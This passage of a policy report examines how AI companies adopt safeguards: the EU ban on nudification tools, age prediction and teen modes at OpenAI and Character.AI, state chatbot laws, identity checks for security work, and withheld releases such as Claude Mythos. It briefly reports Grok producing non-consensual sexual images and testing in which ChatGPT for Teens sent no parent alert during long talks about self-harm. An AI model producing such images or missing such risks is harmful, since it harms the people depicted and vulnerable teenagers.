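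General laws already applied to X but hadn't prevented the images. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the service was growing toward an estimated 83.5 million monthly users. In Vergnolle's view, xAI removed the safeguards or never built them because it cared more about speed, edginess and its market value.

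### The EU ban

Negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU member states then agreed on 7 May to a specific ban on "nudification" apps, according to the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). They added the ban to the amending law that postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Parliament approved the law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the ban has applied since 2 December.

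It covers AI systems that produce realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the conditions under which a provider breaks the law:

- The provider intended the system to produce such material.
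- The system's design makes such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and the system lacks adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

The condition on safeguards makes the ban a mandate for filters, because a general-purpose image generator that can easily make such pictures is legal only if it reliably refuses to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. The invented chatbot company from the first section, with a turnover of €2 billion, would risk a fine of up to €140 million for a missing filter, compared with €60 million for a missing watermark.

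It isn't yet clear how good a filter has to be. The European Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). Enforcement may be uneven. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament were concerned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still had no proper framework for enforcing the ban. Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new rule before it had vigorously enforced the existing ones. The Commission's case against X was still open in early December.

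The ban may have the least effect on the sites that cause most of the harm. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. They found manipulated sexual images of eight women still online, and pages about 22 members that linked to tools for making such images.

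Most of this material is on small sites, often based outside the EU. Their operators have little reputation to protect and may be out of reach of European fines, so neither B nor P gives them much reason to add a filter. Shultz and colleagues therefore recommend placing duties on the businesses these sites depend on, including app stores, payment providers, web hosts and domain registrars.

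## Age checks and time limits in chatbots

A chatbot that allows adults more than it allows children has to work out which users are adults. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or celebrity characters, ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025, and OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users two months later, though no American law in force required either step. Under the inequality in the first section, companies should wait for a law, because users notice most age checks and the strictest involves photographing a passport, so R should be large. When the companies made these changes, families of teenagers who had died by suicide were already suing both of them.

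### Four ways to establish a user's age

*Age assurance* is any method of estimating or proving a user's age. These are the main methods, starting with the one that asks least of users:

1. *Self-declaration.* The user enters a date of birth. This takes seconds and reveals little, but a 14-year-old can claim to be 30. People who tell OpenAI at sign-up that they are under 18 automatically get extra protections, so on its own this method restricts only the teenagers who tell the truth.
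2. *Prediction from behaviour.* Software infers age from how someone uses the service. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the age of the account, the times of day when someone is active, usage patterns over time and the stated age. A help page, OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss. Character.AI considers which characters people choose, according to techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. Users don't have to do anything, but the company studies their habits.
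3. *Face estimation.* The user takes a live selfie, and software judges whether it shows an adult. OpenAI uses an outside company, Persona, for this.
4. *ID document.* Persona reads the date of birth on a passport, driving licence or similar document and checks that the photo matches a selfie. Users can cover the document's number.

Persona asks for a selfie, a document or both, depending on the country. It deletes them within seven days, and OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. That limits what a thief could steal from OpenAI, but users have to trust a second company with their selfie or document. Where verification is available, completing it also stops OpenAI from running age prediction on the account, so adults who dislike having their habits analysed can avoid that analysis only by giving Persona more sensitive information.

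OpenAI's help page gives no error rate for selfies or documents. Its system for predicting age from behaviour misclassified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*, which cites a March 2026 Financial Times report. With 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that rate would mean about 12 million of them are treated as adults. OpenAI may have improved the system since then.

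The 12% figure doesn't cover the opposite mistake, taking an adult for a minor. As with refusal filters, fewer errors of one kind mean more of the other, and OpenAI says it defaults to the teenage version when it isn't confident. Suppose a chatbot has 900 adult users and 100 teenagers. These settings are invented, apart from the 12%:

| Setting | Teenagers missed | Adults misjudged | Adults' share of accounts in the teenage version |
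|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 (12%) | 45 (5%) | 34% |
| Strict | 4 (4%) | 135 (15%) | 58% |

Because adults greatly outnumber teenagers, catching eight more teenagers here means restricting 90 more adults.

An adult whom OpenAI mistakes for a minor keeps their ChatGPT account but loses some features, including sexual, romantic or violent role play. That is a much smaller loss than being locked out, which probably helps explain why OpenAI could accept an imperfect system. OpenAI also emails them an invitation to verify their age. But it doesn't show ads on accounts it thinks belong to minors, so it can lose advertising revenue on each adult it misjudges. That gives it a financial reason to err toward classifying users as adults, contrary to its stated default.

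### OpenAI after the first lawsuit

In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. The company announced parental controls the same month. The main events since then are:

| Date | Outside pressure | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raine family sues | Announces parental controls |
| September 2025 | Federal inquiry begins, and California's attorney general voices concern | Launches parental controls |
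| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243, a law on companion chatbots | Promises erotica for verified adults by December |
| January 2026 | SB 243 takes effect | Starts rolling out age prediction |
| March 2026 | Investors and advisers object to erotica | Postpones it, then shelves it |
| June–July 2026 | Florida sues | Gives teenagers more frequent break reminders |
| August 2026 | Meta settles with states over teenagers' use of social media | Launches ChatGPT for Teens |
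| October 2026 | Eight more states sue | |

Parental controls let a parent set hours when ChatGPT won't work, switch off features such as voice mode and image generation, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Parents can't read the conversations. The controls are opt-in and work only if a parent links their account to the teenager's, so teenagers with inattentive parents are probably the least likely to have them.

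Age prediction closed part of that gap because it doesn't depend on parents. OpenAI introduced it partly in response to lawsuits, but also because it needed a way to tell adults from minors before it could sell adults a less restricted product.

On 14 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many others. He promised to relax them and to allow adult content from December, once age checks were more fully in place (eWeek, *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Yet Again*, 2026). After a backlash, Altman said that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *AI Chatbots’ Coming Age-Verification Headache*, erotica would probably bring high engagement.

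OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT's adult mode in December 2025 and then aimed for the first quarter of 2026. In March it postponed the launch again to work on what it called "a higher priority for more users right now", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. Later that month it shelved the feature indefinitely. Its advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed it, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach". Grok's sexualised images had alarmed investors, according to Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026), which also cites concern inside OpenAI about an age prediction error rate above 10%. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that adult content still had no launch date in September.

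This cancellation is evidence about OpenAI's motives, as a change to a legal deadline would be. If OpenAI had wanted age prediction only to unlock adult content, it could have dropped the system in March, but it built a larger product on top of it. However, OpenAI still faced the lawsuits and could revive adult content later, so the cancellation rules out only the narrowest commercial explanation.

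### ChatGPT for Teens and its missing alerts

Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users in a version called ChatGPT for Teens if they give an age between 13 and 17 or its system classifies them as minors. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) sets out stricter rules, under which the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. It should also steer students towards step-by-step help when they seem to be trying to avoid doing an assignment.

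OpenAI also promised to alert parents with linked accounts in some high-risk situations. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns for children's safety online, tested this. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that a tester posing as a 13-year-old talked about self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent's, and the parent received no alert. Other conversations about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted up to an hour and also triggered no alert. The tests used more than 4,000 prompts, some sent before the August launch and some after. Some protections worked, but others failed, including those meant to stop ChatGPT from doing children's homework.

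Common Sense Media wants stricter rules, so it has an interest in finding faults. But it had also worked with OpenAI, which named it as a partner in July, and its tests are simple enough for others to repeat. OpenAI says its alerts are limited to certain high-risk situations, so some conversations aren't meant to trigger one, but that hardly seems to excuse missing an hour of talk about self-harm. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*, likewise reported that guardrails were not working as promised.

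A safety feature that fails this way may be worse for some families than having none, because a parent who expects an alert may assume that no alert means nothing is wrong.

### Character.AI gives up its main product for minors

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an attachment to one of its characters. That December, the company announced a separate model for teenagers and a notice that would appear after an hour of chatting. In March 2025, it added activity reports for parents. Teenagers could still have long private conversations with characters after these changes.

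After more families sued, Character.AI said on 29 October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the decision to lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. Until the ban began, teenagers could chat for two hours a day, and the company planned to lower that limit in steps, according to Windows Report's *Character.AI to End Open-Ended Chats for Teen Users by November 25*.

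There was a good reason to reduce children's access gradually. KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids* quotes a bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who was concerned that children who lost an AI companion too quickly could be at risk of self-harm or suicide. Even with the phase-in, children had less than four weeks to adjust.

Character.AI gave up much more business with the ban than OpenAI did with any of its measures for teenagers, because conversation with characters was Character.AI's main attraction. The company tried to keep its young users by offering them tools for making videos, stories and streams with the same characters. These tools would have reduced the loss, but they might not have satisfied teenagers who wanted someone to talk to.

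A ban's effectiveness also depends on the age check behind it. Child safety advocates praised the decision, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would identify minors. If its system missed the same share of minors as OpenAI's reportedly did, about one teenager in eight could keep chatting without the protections of the old teenage version.

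### Reminders, caps and limits that save money

The mildest time limits let families decide whether to use them. ChatGPT's *quiet hours*, for example, block access completely, but only if a parent sets them.

Reminders that are on by default reach more people but are easy to dismiss. OpenAI added them for long ChatGPT sessions in early August 2025, a few weeks before the Raine lawsuit. Teenagers who spend a long time in ChatGPT now get them more often, according to OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026). The company doesn't give the interval there, so an outsider would have to run a long session to find out. It also doesn't report whether people stop when they see a reminder.

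A hard cap ends the session even if the user wants to continue. Character.AI's two-hour limit was a hard cap, but it lasted only a few weeks, as a step towards the ban. Companies have a reason to prefer reminders, which cost almost nothing to add and drive away few users. A cap reduces use, which a company selling subscriptions or ads wants to increase.

Companies don't need a law to make them cap the number of messages, although these caps can look similar to time limits on the screen. Chatbot companies commonly limit how much people can use a model within a few hours or a day, and let those who pay more use it more. Such a cap saves computing, so C in the inequality is negative, and it increases the company's income by persuading some users to upgrade.

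Message caps do little to protect anyone from overuse. With a limit of 50 messages every three hours, a programmer might reach the cap in 40 minutes, while a lonely teenager who sends one message every five minutes would send only 36 and could go on all night. When a company cites a usage limit as a safety measure, it's worth checking whether the limit counts time or messages, and whether a user can pay to remove it.

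### What the laws require

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers *companion chatbots*, which can hold a continuing, human-like relationship with a user. Operators must have and publish a procedure for responding to talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis line. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI, take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material, and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The law's text, in LegiScan's *CA SB243*, requires this reminder to be on by default. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

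The word "knows" weakens SB 243, because an operator that never tries to find out users' ages knows of fewer minors and so has fewer duties. OpenAI's age prediction went beyond what SB 243 requires and may have increased the company's duties under it, if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot at all. As of February 2026, no state required everyone to prove their age before using AI, according to the Age Verification Providers Association (2026), whose members sell age checks and would gain from a requirement.

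The industry helped shape this outcome. CalMatters (2025) reported that the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, first opposed SB 243 and then supported it after amendments, while child safety groups withdrew their support. The head of Common Sense Media called the final version "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. The child safety groups preferred AB 1064, which would have kept minors away from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or sexual exchanges, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Tech Policy Press reported that TechNet, whose members include OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, thanked him for his "thoughtful consideration".

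A few months later, OpenAI joined Common Sense Media in proposing a ballot measure to regulate chatbots in California. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the measure as a comprehensive framework. The change makes commercial sense because OpenAI was by then already paying for age prediction, and a rule for everyone would have imposed similar costs on its rivals. OpenAI could also have been trying to prevent stricter regulation.

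Other states followed California. Eichen and Leong (2026) count eleven with chatbot laws by June 2026. They differ in how often a chatbot must remind people that it is an AI, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026):

| States | Adults | Minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No regular reminder | Every three hours |
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
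| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |

Several of these laws have yet to take effect. Oregon's and Washington's start on 1 January 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and Idaho's and Nebraska's on 1 July 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). States also differ on age checks. Some require operators to estimate age, some apply the rules for minors when an operator should reasonably have realised that a user was a minor, and others apply certain restrictions to everybody so no check is needed.

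That last approach avoids the loss of privacy but restricts adults too. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026), who works at a technology policy think tank, argues against both age verification and blanket bans, calling them ineffective ideas borrowed from social media policy. Ambrose prefers parental controls and safeguards against documented harms. But parental controls have the weakness already described, and it's difficult to target a safeguard at children without some idea of which users are children.

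Congress has been slower. In June, the House voted 267 to 117 for a children's online safety package that lacked the duty of care senators considered essential, according to *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that a Senate committee then advanced its own proposals, which also address chatbots. In mid-November, senators still hoped to attach child safety measures to the annual defence bill.

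Rules abroad deal more directly with age. In September 2025, Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that require AI companion services to protect minors from sexual and self-harm content, with age checks where the risk is high. Character.AI's ban came after the codes were registered but before they took effect in March 2026. In Britain, the Online Safety Act has required "highly effective" age checks for online pornography since 2025, including pornography made with AI tools, so ChatGPT's adult content would have needed such a check there. China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like chatbots in December 2025, including a prompt to stop after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor uses an emotional companion. ChatGPT isn't offered in mainland China, so the proposal can't be the reason for OpenAI's safeguards.

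SB 243 is the closest American law to the safeguards that the two companies shipped. Its dates line up with theirs as follows:

| Safeguard | Date | Relation to SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI's notice after an hour | Announced December 2024 | Before the law |
| OpenAI's break reminders | August 2025 | Before the law |
| OpenAI's parental controls | September 2025 | Before the law, which doesn't require them |
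| Character.AI's ban for under-18s | November 2025 | After the governor signed it but before it took effect, and far stricter |
| OpenAI's age prediction | January 2026 | After it took effect, but not required |
| OpenAI's more frequent reminders for teenagers | July 2026 | After it took effect |

### Did lawsuits do the work of a mandate?

Lawsuits seem to have pushed the two companies to act, much as a mandate would have, but did much less to make the safeguards effective. The push is clearer in the case of Character.AI, which stopped offering chat to minors altogether. That went far beyond the reminders and crisis procedure that SB 243 required. However, lawmakers were pressing for stricter rules at the same time, and the company may have hoped to make them unnecessary.

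The evidence that lawsuits influenced OpenAI's safety measures is mostly their timing. OpenAI announced parental controls in the same month as the Raine lawsuit, but it had already added break reminders. Age prediction also served its plans for adult content, and regulators were involved from September 2025. The lawsuits probably made OpenAI move faster and do more, though some of these measures were cheap or useful enough that it might have shipped them anyway.

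The threat of damages had this effect before the courts had decided whether OpenAI was liable. In early December 2026, families were still arguing in San Francisco over whether the law could hold the company responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Their suit is one of 33 coordinated lawsuits, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Even before any verdict, a few dozen cases about dead or injured users can raise P a great deal.

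Lawsuits don't set a standard in advance. No court told OpenAI how many teenagers its age prediction could miss, or how soon an alert had to reach a parent. The company decided both, and outsiders discovered the missing alerts only by testing for them. SB 243 doesn't set such standards either, so it would not have prevented these failures, though a stricter law could have.

Some victims can't easily sue because many online services make users agree in advance to settle disputes in private arbitration. At a Senate hearing about the gaming platform Roblox, law professor Myriam Gilles said that a right to sue that ends in arbitration "is a right in name only" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Two senators have introduced a bill to stop such agreements from applying when a minor is harmed online. If it passed, P would rise for every company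 that relies on them, even though the law wouldn't require any specific safeguard.

The newest lawsuits could also affect what companies promise. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states suing in October mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, including to parents. They also allege that it used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. The accusation about unfounded claims gives OpenAI a reason to make its safeguards work, but also to advertise fewer of them. The allegation about data complicates age prediction, because predicting a child's age from behaviour means analysing data about that child.

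There is little evidence on how many users these measures drove away. Altman's complaint that restrictions made ChatGPT less enjoyable suggests that OpenAI saw a downside, but he was arguing for loosening them at the time. OpenAI's announcements about age prediction and ChatGPT for Teens include no figures for cancellations or reduced use. The company could estimate this well by comparing adults its system narrowly misclassified as minors with adults it narrowly classified correctly. The two groups should be much alike apart from the restrictions, so any difference in how many left would fairly directly measure the safeguard's effect.

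## Identity checks and withheld releases

Filters work poorly when the wording of a request doesn't show what the person intends, as often happens in computer security. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from a developer repairing a program or from someone planning to break into it. Companies have therefore begun to restrict who may use a capability as well as what the model will answer. They rely on *identity verification*, which requires users or organisations to prove who they are before they get access.

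Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people send a company the same request in the same words, and 100 of them are attackers. If the company checks identities, 80% of the honest users and 5% of the attackers get through.

| Policy | Honest users helped | Attackers helped |
|---|---|---|
| Answer everyone | 9,900 | 100 |
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Answer only verified users | 7,920 | 5 |

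A better filter couldn't achieve the third result, because the requests are identical. But 1,980 honest users lose access because they fail the check or don't want to take it.

Users notice the inconvenience of an identity check, but only those who want the extra capability have to complete one. The check can even reduce R, the profit lost to less restrictive rivals, because it lets a company keep as customers the security professionals whom broad filters would drive away.

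### OpenAI's checks on developers

In April 2025, OpenAI began verifying organisations that use its API. Someone at the organisation had to show a government-issued ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, according to IT Brew's *OpenAI’s API verification for orgs a ‘first step,’ say analysts* (2025). Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, each person can now verify only one account or organisation, and the company may also ask for a selfie, a tax or registration number and business documents.

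OpenAI's stated reason was that "a small minority of developers" deliberately broke its usage policies. It didn't answer IT Brew's question about which threats it had in mind.

The features that verification unlocked suggest a second reason. According to a help page quoted in the forum thread *Need verification for o3 streaming despite being Tier 5?*, verified organisations could stream answers from o3, receiving the words as the model produced them. They could also see reasoning summaries from o3 and three other models. In *Why can non-verified organisations use GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, but not stream them?*, a developer complained that a model should be either fully available or fully restricted.

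The complaint has some merit, since a dangerous answer is just as dangerous when it arrives all at once. Restricting streaming could still have a safety purpose, because a company can check a complete answer before sending it. A safety reason for restricting reasoning summaries is harder to find, but the summaries are valuable to anyone who wants to copy the model.

### Safety or protection against copying

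*Distillation* means training one AI model on the output of a stronger one. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled OpenAI's, OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it took countermeasures to protect its intellectual property, including choosing carefully which capabilities to include in released models. The identity checks followed about three months later. Forrester expected them to help OpenAI block developers based in hostile countries (*OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models*). The timing and the choice of features are only circumstantial evidence that the checks were meant to prevent copying, but they fit that purpose better than the stated one.

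Anthropic has been more open about the copying of its models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind a finished answer. Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it said fraudsters used most.

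The figures work out to an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could easily reach that number, so a usage limit would restrict many ordinary customers. Identity checks suit this problem better because finding thousands of people with valid passports is much harder than opening thousands of accounts.

Anthropic presents copying as a safety problem too, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but a cheap copy also takes customers from Anthropic, so the company would have a reason to prevent copying even if every copy were harmless. The interests a check protects are better evidence of a company's motive than the company's description of the check. A check on users who want to write software exploits mainly protects the people attackers would target, while a check on users who want to see reasoning summaries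 mainly protects the developer's investment. Protection against copying adds to B, the private benefit, which helps explain why companies adopted these checks without a law even though users dislike them.

### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, as Fortune (2026) reported. In April, OpenAI announced it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work and can analyse a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI initially limited this model to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. It also gave American and British government institutes access so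 they could test the model's abilities and safeguards.

Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described OpenAI's cyber access programme as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. Some restrictions remain, and OpenAI warns that even approved users may meet refusals. The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only Red reduces them on Astra. Access to the specialised GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval.

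Individual applicants need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and OpenAI rejects anyone whose documents show that they are under 18. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline for the keys as 1 September, though OpenAI's help page later gave 1 October. The keys address the risk that criminals will hijack a verified user's login to get that user's access. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, pointed out this risk to IT Brew in 2025.

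OpenAI has extended the approach to biology. On 30 October, it released GPT-6 Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, only to organisations approved through a trusted-access programme.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says a request may appear when someone tries to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine checks. Users must show a physical government ID and may have to take a live selfie, while organisations must also give their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic says it does this to prevent abuse, enforce its policies and comply with legal obligations.

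Security professionals who want fewer refusals have to prove more. Since October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels:

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations | Identity or business check and a description of the work |
| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Organisations, up to 75 users | Proof of professional security testing, and staff background checks |
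| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test such systems, and an in-depth review with the US government |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, though high demand has slowed Red Team decisions. Participants must let Anthropic retain data about their use, unless their organisation has an exemption. This lets the company look for misuse by people who passed the check, but a security firm may not want records of its clients' weaknesses on another company's servers.

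Tiers whose users could do more harm require more evidence. This fits a safety motive much better than OpenAI's restriction on streaming did.

### Privacy and exclusion

OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, an outside firm that also checks the ages of some ChatGPT users. In the forum thread about GPT-5, one developer wrote that Persona "wont get my picture", and another called the demand for biometric data authoritarian. TechRadar reported that Anthropic's checks worried some users too. Anthropic says that Persona holds the IDs and selfies, and that Anthropic doesn't train models on them but can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal. These limits help, but customers still have to trust Anthropic and Persona.

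Some honest users can't pass the identity checks. Both companies reject digital IDs, and a developer in Poland complained that his identity card and driving licence existed only on his phone. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a long-standing customer said their ID was accepted but they were then refused access without explanation. OpenAI says that staff cannot manually override a result or give details of a decision. In late 2026, it removed some Daybreak Blue users' access because of its own technical error and told them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval.

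Forum complaints don't show how common such failures are. To find out, outsiders would need to know what share of honest applicants each company rejects, preferably by country.

Exclusion can also affect competition between security firms. A testing firm can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team tier with a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. Without that or similar recognition, it needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and evidence of recent work, which a new firm may not have. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to its most capable model. OpenAI has said it isn't "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and that it prefers objective criteria. But OpenAI writes the criteria, and a rejected applicant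 can't appeal to a licensing regulator.

### Does any law require these checks?

No American or European law specifically requires AI companies to identify the people who use their models for security work. China has required providers of synthetic-media services to verify users' real identities since 2023, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its chatbot there.

The United States came closest to a general rule in January 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. Egan, Simon and colleagues (2024) explained in *Know Your Cloud Customer* that the proposal would also have let the bureau restrict business with particular foreign customers or places linked to cyberattacks.

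The proposed rule appears never to have become final. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind its provisions on AI training, but not the 2021 order behind its customer checks. Even a final rule would have applied mainly to companies that rent out computing power, so it might not have covered someone who only sends questions to a chatbot.

The US export-control order of June 2026 barred all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those who worked for Anthropic, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Anthropic was already checking some users' identity documents by then, but not everyone's, so it had to shut off both models for all customers.

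The government lifted the order after 18 days. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. A company that already knows its users' nationalities could keep serving Americans under a similar order, so the June episode made identity checks more useful without making them compulsory. Checks that companies introduced before June are therefore better evidence of voluntary adoption than later ones.

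### Four releases that companies held back

A company that doesn't trust its filters can withhold a whole model. Before Mythos, OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early text generator, and Voice Engine, which can imitate a person's voice from a 15-second recording. It also delayed an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's controls.

| | GPT-2 | Voice Engine | OpenAI's open-weight model | Claude Mythos Preview |
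|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from | February 2019 | March 2024 | July 2025 | April 2026 |
| Stated danger | Fake news, impersonation and spam | Impersonation, especially in an election year | High-risk uses that OpenAI could not stop after release | Large-scale hacking |
| Who had access | The public got smaller versions, and some researchers got the full one | A small group of partners | No public access | About 50 organisations, later about 200 |
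| Length of delay | Nine months | More than a year | About three weeks after the final postponement | Nine weeks until a similar model's release |
| What ended it | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse | No general release in the first year | OpenAI completed further safety tests | Anthropic built stronger filters |

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and studied misuse along the way. Sceptics called the delay a publicity stunt. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so it lost little by waiting, and a month after announcing the delay it created a for-profit arm to attract investors. But publicity doesn't explain the staged release or the misuse research. The delay became less useful in August 2019, when two graduate students published their own copy of the full-sized model.

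OpenAI gave up more by withholding Voice Engine, because other companies were already selling voice cloning. A sceptic could reply that OpenAI still profited from the technology by using it for ChatGPT's ready-made voices, while avoiding lawsuits over impersonation. Withholding the cloning tool was still a real safeguard, though a cautious company could afford to do it.

The commercial explanation is strongest for OpenAI's open-weight model. Sam Altman announced the last postponement on the day Moonshot released a powerful open-weight model, Kimi K2, and some observers suspected OpenAI wanted to avoid an unfavourable comparison. OpenAI later published tests in which it had trained its model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The safety work was therefore real, though it could have overlapped with work to make the model more competitive.

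### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it wouldn't make its new model, Mythos Preview, generally available. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One of them, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it.

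Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair flaws before attackers had similar tools, and offered up to $100 million in free use. In early June, it added 150 organisations in areas such as power, water and healthcare, and NATO reportedly also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

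The software developer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, 2026). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but said it was unclear how much the model helps in practice with finding them.

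Epoch AI's assessment supports the restriction better than it supports Anthropic's publicity, which emphasized how many flaws the model had found. Exploiting flaws is more dangerous than finding them. The seven-month figure also suggests that defenders might have a head start of roughly that length if Anthropic kept the model private and rivals followed the usual trend.

Defenders needed much of that time because they still had to fix flaws after finding them. CyberScoop cited a joint report by three security organisations warning that attackers using AI could find and exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them.

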